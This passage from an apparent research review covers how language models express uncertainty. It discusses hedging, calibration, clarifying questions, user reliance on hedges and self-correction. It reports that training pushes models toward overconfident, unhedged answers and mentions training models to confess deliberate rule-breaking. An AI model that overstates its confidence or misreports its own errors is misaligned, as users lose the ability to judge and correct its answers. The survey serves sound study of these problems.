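| presumably | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

On PopQA, as expected, the model's confidence is highest when it says "probably" and lowest when it says "possibly". But the difference is 0.16, and the confidence behind each word varies by about as much from sentence to sentence. The order also doesn't hold across subjects. The model's answers are much steadier when it says "possibly" about science than when it says "probably" about an obscure film director. To interpret a hedge, a user would also have to know how well the model handles the subject, and a user who knew that would need the hedge less.

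Some models' markers carried over better from one set to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was 0.08 within a set and 0.12 across sets. However, its markers had nearly the same average confidence, with a spread of about 8% of the mean. This makes the confidence behind a hedge easy to predict, but the user learns very little from which hedge the model chose. In general, larger models used their hedges more consistently but did not separate them any better.

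The rank order of the markers gives only limited support to the idea of a private vocabulary. For GPT-5, the average rank correlation between one set of questions and another was 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order, but much of this came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, including to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A user can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but usually not much from which hedge it uses. Unhedged sentences don't always go with higher confidence, either. On the science questions, GPT-5's had an average confidence of 0.74, below the 0.81 for sentences with "most likely".

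These experiments may not describe spontaneous hedges well. Liu and Cohan told the models to hedge their answers, kept the answers short and switched off extended reasoning where they could. Some hedges look like mere compliance with the instruction. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in fizzy drinks was "likely" carbon dioxide, although none of its 20 other answers contradicted this. An unprompted assistant might hedge more selectively, but the *MetaFaith* results suggest that it would also hedge much less often.

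### Finding the right word

A model may hedge poorly because it lacks a usable signal of its uncertainty, or because it has one and fails to put it into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, isolated the second problem by giving models the uncertainty as numbers. They drew 100 probabilities from a known distribution, presented them as the output of another prediction system, and asked nine models to choose the best description from a fixed list ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". A second list described how certain the prediction was.

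The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same numbers again. But their choices did not follow the size of the numbers well, especially when they were describing how certain a prediction was. Context also affected their choices, so the same figures could get a different phrase in a cancer prediction than in a restaurant recommendation. The models might have been bad at summarising 100 numbers, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues repeated the test with the summary already worked out. This made the models less sensitive to context but did not solve the problem.

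Most of the nine models were small, though the group included GPT-5.4. The scoring also penalised models for leaving some phrases unused, so a model with a narrow vocabulary lost points even if it kept its phrases in order. Translating someone else's numbers into words also differs from reporting one's own doubt. Still, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models had trouble with the wording even when they were given the numbers, so it is unsafe to conclude from a badly chosen hedge that a model has no internal signal of uncertainty.

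### What a perfect hedge could achieve

Even if a model put its confidence into words perfectly, its hedges would identify errors only as well as that confidence does. For factual questions, that usually means an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. In the results that Yona and colleagues collected, a method that measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. For biographies written by GPT-4o mini, the values were only 0.68 to 0.72.

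In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, which had an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the model's error rate from 25% to 5% also removed 52% of its right answers. They had adjusted the confidence scores until calibration was almost perfect, so the loss came only from the overlap between the scores of right and wrong answers.

Of 100 such answers, 75 are right and 25 are wrong. Withholding the less confident ones leaves 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about one in eight of the remaining answers is still wrong. With an AUROC of 0.85, the model would lose about 28% of its right answers. The loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, and Yona and colleagues know of no method that reaches that level on questions that depend heavily on factual knowledge.

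Yona and colleagues recommend hedging over withholding because it keeps correct answers that withholding would discard. In the same example, the model could give all 100 answers and hedge the 59 it would otherwise have withheld. Of the hedged answers, 39 would be right and 20 wrong. A user who checked only those would catch 20 of the 25 errors, but would also check 39 correct answers and miss the 5 errors that had no hedge. The hedges would be useful, but much weaker than a warning that an answer is wrong, because most hedged answers would be right.

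The limit may be lower for recalling facts than for other work. The probe that Yuan and colleagues trained on a small model's hidden states reached 0.95 on new maths problems. A wrong sum may leave traces in the working that a misremembered birthplace doesn't. Training models to confess their misbehaviour worked for deliberate rule-breaking but did not carry over to factual errors. Yona and colleagues suggest this may be because the model has no internal sign of the error to report.

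### Faithful hedges and correct ones

The unhedged errors in the example may still match the model's uncertainty, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. If it always names Luganville as the capital of Vanuatu instead of Port Vila, stating that answer without a hedge gets a perfect faithfulness score. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and think that only better knowledge can remove them. A hedge on that answer would help the user but overstate the model's uncertainty.

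A model that gives the right answer in 12 of 20 samples and another answer in the rest should hedge even when it answers correctly, and that hedge should not count as a failure. A test of whether a model reports its uncertainty should compare its wording with its other answers to the same question. Comparing the wording with the facts instead tests whether the hedges protect users. Liu and colleagues found only a weak to moderate relationship between the two kinds of accuracy in most of their models, so good results on one test do not guarantee good results on the other.

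Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is the easier goal, because everything a model needs for it is already inside the model. The model would have to detect that its confidence is 0.6 and choose a phrase to match, without knowing whether 0.6 is justified. Faithful hedging is therefore possible in principle, but introspection experiments suggest that detecting confidence is difficult in practice, because models report even strong artificial disturbances unreliably.

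### Why training may discourage hedges

Developers may have trained some hedging out of their models. The early evidence comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which tested nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The models rarely said how sure they were unless prompted. With various prompts designed to encourage this, they expressed certainty in 20% of answers and doubt in 14%. On multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance of guessing correctly, answers with a confident phrase were right 53% of the time and answers with a doubtful one 32%. Doubtful answers were therefore less likely to be right, but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

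Zhou and colleagues then looked for the stage of training that produced the confidence. In the GPT-3 family, they compared a version fresh from pre-training, one fine-tuned on example dialogues, and one further trained on human preferences. The first two expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the third expressed certainty more often. A publicly available reward model also scored certainty above doubt when they gave it openings such as "I think it's" as replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of doubt −1.86. The openings contained no answer, so the differences in score could only come from style.

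The human preferences behind such models were much less lopsided. In the datasets used to train that reward model, doubtful phrases appeared in 5.02% of the answers people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. People may have rejected some of these answers for other faults, since a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong. But a reward model scores every answer by the same learned rule, so even a slight preference in the data could become steady pressure against hedging. Fein and colleagues still found the pattern in 2026 in the five reward models they tested.

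Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, another kind of training used for reasoning models, could have a similar effect. In this training, a program checks the model's final answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes the usual scheme, in which a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. A model that writes "possibly 42" gets the same score as one that writes "42", so the scheme encourages the model to answer but gives it no incentive to hedge accurately.

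Several experiments have found that models become overconfident under such rewards. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition maths. Accuracy improved, but average confidence rose steadily during training and a measure of overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared this kind of reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more, but fine-tuning produced much better calibration.

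The same work suggests this is because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows in some of its attempts. When the experimenters sampled 64 attempts at each question, the model's confidence hardly varied between them, so there were few well-calibrated attempts for the training to reinforce. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise concludes that rewarding correctness does not produce calibration, which needs its own training. Whether a model becomes overconfident or underconfident seems to depend on the reward. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), some reward schemes made models relatively overconfident and others relatively underconfident.

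It is less certain how much of this applies to commercial assistants, because, as *Honesty over Accuracy* points out, the companies behind the leading reasoning models have not documented their reward functions. These experiments also mostly measured numerical confidence, and a model could give overconfident numbers while its wording still conveyed some of its uncertainty. In the *MetaFaith* experiments, however, models with post-training hedged somewhat more faithfully than the two base models when instructed to hedge. One family, Tulu 3, improved slightly at each stage, from 0.52 after fine-tuning on examples to 0.55 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Post-training may therefore make models less likely to hedge unprompted but better at it when asked.

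Training can also change the uncertainty that a hedge is supposed to express. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that models have well-calibrated signals of uncertainty after pre-training and that post-training degrades them, partly by concentrating a model's answers on the one it already gave most often. Suppose a model gives one wrong date in 12 of 20 samples and other dates in the rest, then gives that same wrong date in all 20 after post-training. Stating the date without a hedge was unfaithful before but now counts as faithful, because repeated sampling no longer reveals any doubt. The faithfulness score has risen even though the answer is no more accurate.

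## Do hedges and check-ins help users catch errors?

People may ignore a hedge that matches the model's uncertainty, or respond to an arbitrary one by looking the answer up, so a hedge's accuracy doesn't settle whether it helps. In *I'm Not Sure, But...*, an early experiment on how people respond to hedges, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and gave most of them answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. One group saw answers without hedges. Two other groups saw hedges in half of the answers, with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" for one group and impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems" for the other.

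People who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly than people who saw plain answers. Impersonal hedges seemed to have similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises the study as finding that hedges lowered acceptance without improving accuracy, but Kim and colleagues report that accuracy rose.

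The rise in accuracy is surprising because the experimenters placed the hedges at random, on right and wrong answers alike. The questions were yes-or-no and half of the answers were right, so rejecting more right and wrong answers equally would have left accuracy unchanged. Participants must have become warier of the wrong answers in particular. They could follow links or search the web, so the hedges probably helped by prompting some of them to look for the answer. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues traced the gain to lower reliance on wrong answers, although participants still sometimes relied on them.

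People also respond to small differences in wording. Zhou and colleagues, who found that a reward model penalised doubtful phrases, also measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. People relied on 4% of answers after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". A model's choice of one hedge over another usually reveals little about its confidence, so people may give these differences too much weight.

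For a hedge to lead to a caught error, the user has to suspect the answer, check it, find the mistake and act on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people handle AI errors. Nearly all measured reliance, but few measured suspicion or checking directly, so it is often unclear whether people who rely less on an AI have caught its errors or have just become wary of everything it tells them. Two experiments from autumn 2026 help separate these possibilities.

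### Hedges placed exactly on the errors

Poelitz and colleagues used a puzzle in which a person and an AI see different things. The person has a picture of a four-piece pattern. The AI has 24 similar-looking pieces and has to place the ones the person describes. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two of them, the AI may place the wrong one without the person seeing it.

In recordings of such sessions with GPT-4.1, the AI often just repeated the person's words when it reported a placement. Poelitz and colleagues showed the recordings to 210 people in the UK, who played the person giving instructions. For each placement, participants estimated how likely it was to be correct and rated how confident the AI sounded. They also chose whether to accept the placement, have it changed, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Every group judged the same placements,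 and only the AI's messages or the view of the board differed between groups.

| What people saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 86 |
| Message with a description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 86 |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong placements only | 74% | 36% | 59 |
| Description, plus hedges triggered by the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 57 |
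| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 83 |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong placements as readily as right ones, although only about 36% of the placements were right. When the messages precisely described the chosen piece, people accepted significantly fewer wrong placements, because they could compare the description with the pattern in front of them. The AI sounded just as confident as before and expressed no doubt, so the improvement came from giving people something to check.

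The researchers then added hedges to about half of the wrong placements and to none of the right ones. People accepted 34% of the hedged placements, down from 59% with the description alone, a statistically significant drop. They accepted 74% of the right placements, down from 79%, which was not a significant change. Overall, people who saw these hedges distinguished right from wrong placements about as well as people who could see the board.

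People in this group accepted 37% of wrong placements that had no hedge, down from 51%, and the AI also sounded less confident about them. There is therefore no sign that hedging some answers gave people false confidence in the rest. The hedges may have made people more cautious throughout, though Poelitz and colleagues report no significance test for the drop in acceptance.

The researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges, which an actual assistant could not do. The result shows how much people could gain from hedges that never appear on a right answer.

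### Hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty

For another group, Poelitz and colleagues used the same wording but let the model's uncertainty determine where it appeared. In a separate request, they gave GPT-4.1 the same information and asked it to divide its belief among the 24 pieces. They then calculated the entropy of these probabilities:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability given to each piece, and the sum runs over all the pieces. Entropy is zero if the model puts all the probability on one piece, and rises as the probability is spread more widely. A hedge appeared whenever entropy exceeded 1.34, which is roughly its value when four pieces are equally likely. The researchers chose this threshold so that hedges would be about as frequent as errors.

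Of the hedged placements, 29 (69%) were wrong and 13 were right. That is barely better than chance, because about 64% of all placements in the study were wrong. The model's confidence only weakly separated right placements from wrong ones across all recorded turns (AUROC 0.65), and it did no better than chance on the turns in the user study (AUROC 0.5).

People still took the hedges seriously, rating the AI as sounding about as unsure as it did with the perfectly placed hedges. They accepted 41% of wrong placements with a hedge, compared with 57% for the description alone, and 49% of right placements with a hedge, compared with 87%. They accepted 62% of wrong placements without a hedge, compared with 56%.

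Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Their figures are consistent with this but do not establish it. They treated this part of the study as exploratory, and none of the differences in acceptance they tested between this group and the descriptions-only group was significant. They did not separately test the fall from 87% to 49%. The rise from 56% to 62% is small, and the equivalent figure for perfectly placed hedges fell, so the study gives little evidence that unhedged errors became more convincing.

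The comparison between the two kinds of hedge is firmer. People accepted right placements 37 percentage points more often than wrong ones when the hedges were perfectly placed, but only 10 points more often when the hedges were based on the model's uncertainty. The difference between these gaps was significant. Both kinds of hedge used the same wording, so the difference came from where they appeared.

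The hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment were random, yet they improved accuracy. The difference may be that a warning helps more when people have another source of information. Kim and colleagues' participants could search for the answer, while the people judging the puzzle had only a description and the target pattern, and couldn't see which other pieces the AI might have confused with the right one. Poelitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores affected which recommendations people accepted but did not improve their decisions, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them.

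The study has two limits, which could bias its results in opposite directions. Participants judged recordings, so they got no explanation when they asked for one, and a live conversation might have let them resolve more of their doubts. They also had nothing else to do, whereas people in everyday use are usually trying to finish a task and may pay less attention to a hedge.

### Why the model's doubt missed its errors

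Poelitz and colleagues also examined why the model's uncertainty was such a poor guide. GPT-4.1 gave an average probability of 97% to the pieces it placed, but it was right only 53% of the time. When they asked it separately for its beliefs, the average probability was 55%. These probabilities were much better calibrated, but they were no better than the original ones at separating right placements from wrong ones.

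To find out what affected the models' uncertainty, the researchers replayed recorded turns with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, changing one thing at a time. In one test, they made the instructions vaguer in steps, from a full description that included the piece's number to "Place the next piece." The error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and average entropy rose from 1.29 to 2.77. The models' uncertainty therefore responded well to missing information in the request.

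In the other test, the researchers kept the instruction the same and added similar pieces to the set. Errors rose from 19% to 50%, but entropy hardly changed. The models often moved their belief to a single wrong piece rather than dividing it between the right piece and the similar ones. When the models saw the pieces as images, their preferred piece changed in 38% of turns once the set included similar ones, and 79% of those changes were to one of the similar pieces, against about 15% by chance. The models were almost as confident in the wrong piece as they had been in the right one.

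These errors, like the "honest mistakes" that Yona and colleagues describe, will usually lack a hedge if hedging depends on the model's uncertainty. In the puzzle, hedging whenever entropy was above its median would have flagged 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones.

### How seldom the models asked

A model that cannot tell which piece the user means could also ask. When the pieces appeared as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. With written descriptions of the pieces, the figures were 1.6%, 8.8% and 23.8%. Nearly all of these questions named the piece that was causing confusion. General hedges appeared on fewer than 1% of turns.

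Only GPT-5 showed any sign of asking when a question was most needed. When given images, GPT-5 asked on 22% of the turns where the AI in the original recording had placed the wrong piece and on 11% of the turns where that AI had placed the right one. When it was given written descriptions instead, the difference was small and not significant. The other two models asked too rarely to show a pattern. GPT-5.5, released eight months after GPT-5, asked less often, so newer models don't necessarily ask more.

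The models' uncertainty had some influence on their behaviour, as all three were less likely to place a piece when entropy was high. Each step towards vaguer instructions made GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 about 24 percentage points less likely to place a piece, compared with 9 points for GPT-4.1. But the models placed pieces about as often when there were similar alternatives as when there weren't, even though similar alternatives also caused many errors.

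### What people do after answering a question

Asking more often would give an assistant better information, but it could also affect how carefully the user reads the answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people. Each person used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, renting a flat or arranging a group dinner. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the rest immediately.

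Every task had three fixed requirements. Each person received three answers. One met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. For example, a user needs a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant asks whether they would rather install it themselves. When the user says yes, the assistant recommends a lock that is easy to install but takes two weeks to arrive, which misses the deadline. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the error without outside knowledge.

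People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the answers unchanged, compared with 46% for people who had not. Acceptance rose from 61% to 76% for correct answers and from 39% to 52% for faulty ones. All three differences were significant. The questions made people more willing to accept an answer but hardly better at telling correct answers from faulty ones. The gap in acceptance between the two was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them.

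They also spent less time on the answers. The average time before they opened the evaluation page fell from 81 to 55 seconds, and the time they then took to decide fell from 81 to 60 seconds. Reading time also fell for correct answers, from 76 to 53 seconds, so the difference can't be entirely due to people without questions finding more errors and stopping to examine them. Participants consulted the linked sources for 37% of answers after questions and 46% without them, but this difference was not significant.

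General trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. But people who had answered the assistant's questions felt that it understood their needs better, were more satisfied with it, and felt less need to double-check its answers. When asked directly, 81% of this group agreed that the questions made them trust the final response more.

Some of the additional acceptance was a benefit. The assistant used people's replies to its questions, so its answers suited them better, and requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% of answers to 11%. Accepting a correct and suitable answer without further discussion saves the user work.

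The increase in accepted errors was mostly confined to the topics the assistant had asked about. People who had answered its questions accepted 60% of answers when the error was on one of those topics and 43% when it was on the topic the assistant had not asked about, which is close to the 39% for people who had answered no questions. Those who had answered questions also pointed out the error in only 23% of answers when it was on a topic they had discussed, compared with 37% when it was elsewhere.

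In the smart lock example, the question shows that the assistant knows who will install the lock, but it is no evidence that the assistant has checked the delivery date. People who read the installation paragraph less critically because of the question therefore trust that paragraph more than the question justifies.

### Feeling understood or getting a better answer

Zheng and colleagues cannot tell how much of the effect came from the questions themselves. When the assistant asked about a topic, its answer on that topic followed the user's choice; otherwise, it picked one of the two options at random. Answers given after a question were therefore more personal, and people may have accepted them because they liked what they read.

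Research on conversation suggests another explanation. People use questions and replies to establish that they understand each other well enough to continue, which linguists call grounding. After discussing who will install the lock, a user may think everything about installation is settled and see little reason to return to it. Under either explanation, errors close to the questions should be harder to notice.

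Zheng and colleagues think that both contributed. Personalisation may largely explain why people accepted particular paragraphs, but it does not easily explain why they felt less need to check the whole answer. Zheng and colleagues also mention familiarity, since people can read faster about a topic they have already considered. An experiment could help separate these explanations by personalising the answers without asking questions, for example by using preferences that participants had given earlier.

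At the end of the study, the researchers described each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. People who reported noticing the specific problem had accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of cases, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected that something was wrong and 92% for those who had noticed nothing. Participants already knew about the errors when they answered, so hindsight may have influenced their reports. Still, the results suggest that a vague suspicion often does little to stop people from accepting an error. A hedge that makes a user uneasy without indicating what to check may fail for the same reason.

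The experiment used only errors that people could find by comparing the answer with the requirements. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found an error of this kind and only one found a factual error, which required checking a source. Zheng and colleagues therefore left factual errors out of the main study, so whether questions help people catch them is unknown. Participants also did not have to live with their choices, and might have read more carefully if they had been buying a car with their own money.

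### When displayed doubt replaces checking

Some interfaces show uncertainty as numbers or colours instead of words. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three such displays in an experiment with 192 people. The participants answered eight difficult medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group received the answers alone. The other groups also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

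The diagram reduced checking. The estimated chance that a participant would click on a source fell from 56% to 32%, and the chance of a web search fell from 34% to 25%. Participants shown the diagram also reported relying on the AI more often, although they did not agree with it more. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a check. One participant said they looked no further because the AI tool had summarised all the key information.

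However, some of the checks they skipped were unnecessary. People with the diagram searched the web for 16% of the questions the AI had answered correctly and 34% of those it had answered wrongly. People without any uncertainty display searched for about 34% of all questions, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. The diagram may therefore have saved people effort on correct answers, but it did not help them answer more questions correctly.

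The shading instead raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and agreement with wrong answers rose about as much as agreement with right ones. Villavicencio and colleagues think the shading reassured people about particular parts of an answer. Someone who sees a few red words in a long answer may assume the unmarked words are reliable. This kind of false confidence did not appear with well-placed hedges in the puzzle study.

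Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. The questions were hard enough that checking often failed. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the final answers, but got only half of them right, the rate expected from guessing. The researchers also used the model's uncertainty scores without correcting for its overconfidence, and better scores might have produced a different result.

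People may also check less because they misunderstand what confidence means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some understood a confidence score as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

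Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, each of whom saw one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers carried a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence advising the user to double-check. People rated the answers' accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers marked high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low-confidence averaged 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and incorrect ones 3.62. Confidence marks therefore affected people's ratings about as much as correctness did, though both effects were small.

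### General warnings

Many assistants show a permanent notice such as "AI can make mistakes". Unlike a hedge, it is the same for every answer, so it cannot help a user decide which ones to check. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one of the studies, a general warning did not change how far medical students followed ChatGPT's advice on a diagnosis.

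More detailed warnings can reduce trust without making people surer of when to rely on an assistant. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared the usual notice with a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example from a health conversation. Among 500 participants, average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the usual notice and 2.73 with the cards. Confidence in deciding when to use AI for such questions did not differ significantly (3.97 with the notice and 3.85 with the cards). Some of the cards also explained how language models produce these errors, but this had no significant effect on either measure.

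The experiment measured attitudes, so it cannot show whether people checked more or found more errors. The effects also depended on how much participants knew about AI. Those who knew more were more confident in their decisions if they had seen the cards. Those who knew less lost more trust in AI but did not become more confident about when to use it. A warning may give them a reason to avoid the assistant even when it would be useful.

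Telling users about an assistant's specific weaknesses looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people received descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail, and became better at detecting its errors in three tasks. Developers can compile such descriptions from an assistant's past mistakes, so the descriptions do not depend on the model detecting its own errors. They could also cover mistakes it makes with full confidence, which its hedges tend to miss.

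## When a model says "wait, that is wrong", has it detected an error?

Unlike a hedge, which signals that an answer might be wrong, "wait, that's wrong" points to a particular mistake. A user who reads it will probably assume that the assistant checked its work, found an error and is about to fix it. A model can have one of these abilities without the others.

### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

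*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides self-correction into three stages: detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the first wrong step, and producing a right answer. Li gave three older models 500 school-level maths problems and showed each model its own wrong solutions. One test asked the model to judge whether the solution was correct. Another asked it to check every step and fix any errors.

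| Model | Right at first attempt | Own errors detected | Own errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 17 of 30 (57%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 137 of 168 (82%) | 45 of 168 (27%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 15 of 148 (10%) | 43 of 148 (29%) |

GPT-3.5 detected most of its errors but repaired only about a quarter. Claude 3 Haiku repaired nearly three times as many errors as it detected, perhaps because it solved some problems again without detecting an error. The detection rates are hard to interpret, however, because Li tested only wrong solutions, and a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%.

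The strongest model, DeepSeek, repaired the smallest share of its errors, but it had only 25 left afterwards, compared with 123 for GPT-3.5 and 105 for Claude. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" mistakes. About 77% of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading the problem or faulty logic, while 62% of GPT-3.5's were slips in calculation. A low repair rate can simply mean that a model has already avoided the easy mistakes. But the models classified their own errors. DeepSeek also made only 30, so its true repair rate could plausibly be anything from 6% to 35%.

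Li also gave each model its own earlier answer about where the error was. This hint lowered the repair rate to 15% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for Claude, possibly because it often pointed to the wrong step. Li concludes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors with a hint and five without. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a small Qwen model had to find a single planted error in a chain of arithmetic or an equation. It sometimes picked the right step and sometimes a later one.

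### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the information to fix it, or because it has the information but fails to use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) distinguished these cases by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. For example, when the question was 1 + 1 and the prefilled reply read "The answer is 3", one model ended its turn without correcting the error. When the same wrong answer was in the user's message, the model corrected it to 2.

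Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot score of 0 means the model does equally well whether the error is the user's or in its own reply, and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. On very simple questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7% when it was in its own reply. Its score was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997 = 0.57.

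Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Tsui then repeated the test on the open models, adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

| Average accuracy of the open models | Very simple questions | School maths with planted errors | Harder maths with errors made by language models |
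|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's reply | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Error in the user's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |

The single word reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also reduced it, but by less. The models could therefore fix many of these errors but didn't try to.

Tsui notes that the experiment's design cannot separate who made an error from where it appears. A model starts a new reply after an error in the user's message, but an error in its own reply may look like the end of a finished answer. The experiment therefore cannot establish what the term "blind spot" suggests, that models overlook mistakes because the mistakes are their own.

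A simpler explanation is the training data. In the ordinary example dialogues that Tsui examined, the typical reply contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while examples written by reasoning models typically contained 30 to 170. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of those examples were not about maths, so the model probably learned a habit of going back over its text.

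Planted errors can also make models look more capable than they are. When Tsui took mistakes that small models had made themselves and moved them into the user's message, so that they seemed to be someone else's, the models answered correctly in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Prompting a model to look again is of limited use if it can't recognise the mistake.

### How "wait" can cause a check

Tsui added "Wait" to every reply, so the word could not have been a sign that a model had detected anything. It still led to corrections. Models learn from text in which "wait" often comes before a second look, and they tend to produce one when they continue from the word.

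Tsui found that a direction in two small models' hidden states distinguished errors in the user's message from errors in the model's reply. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B's activations towards the "user's message" side raised its accuracy on the school maths problems from 2% to as much as 31%. But adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so the word seems to prompt correction through some other mechanism.

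When a model writes "wait" unprompted, it may have already detected an error, or it may write the word out of habit and find an error as a result. The correction could be genuine in both cases, but only in the first would the model have detected the error before writing "wait". A user who sees only the text can't tell which happened.

Making a model reconsider can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) had a small Qwen model answer 500 maths problems many times, then answer again with a cue beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of 320,000 pairs of answers, 50,574 changed from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong.

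These counts mean the second attempt fixed about 23% of the wrong answers and replaced about 23% of the right ones with wrong ones. Accuracy rose because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. A model that was right 80% of the time and changed its answers at the same rates would fall to about 66%. Stronger models may well lose fewer right answers, but other experiments have found the same risk. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), prompting a model to reflect on questions of medium difficulty helped when most of its candidate answers were wrong, and often did harm when at least half were right. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) found that early rounds of revision fixed many free-form answers, while later rounds increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones.

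Reflection can be more selective after training. In *REIN* (2026), a model trained to reflect corrected only 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%), but it made just 22 of 2,454 right ones wrong (0.9%).

### What reasoning models do with a planted error

Reasoning models often write "wait" without being prompted. On Tsui's test, they had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own reply. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91% accuracy when the error was in its own reply, compared with 57% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reasoning training. Adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3 to 90%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B scored 4.5%, or 79% when "Wait" was added. With the mode on, it scored 89%. Much of the reasoning models' advantage on this test therefore comes from simply rechecking their work.

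DeepSeek-R1 also did well in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, solving 89% of school maths problems when its working contained an error and 96% when it did not. With an error, the two smallest models solved about 10%. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, solved 66% when the error was in working it had begun itself, but only 24% when another model had written the working. Its self-correction seems to depend partly on the style of the text it is continuing.

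These scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. Outside researchers can't insert text into the replies of most commercial assistants, so there are few comparable figures for the newest assistants.

### Do reflective passages change the answer?

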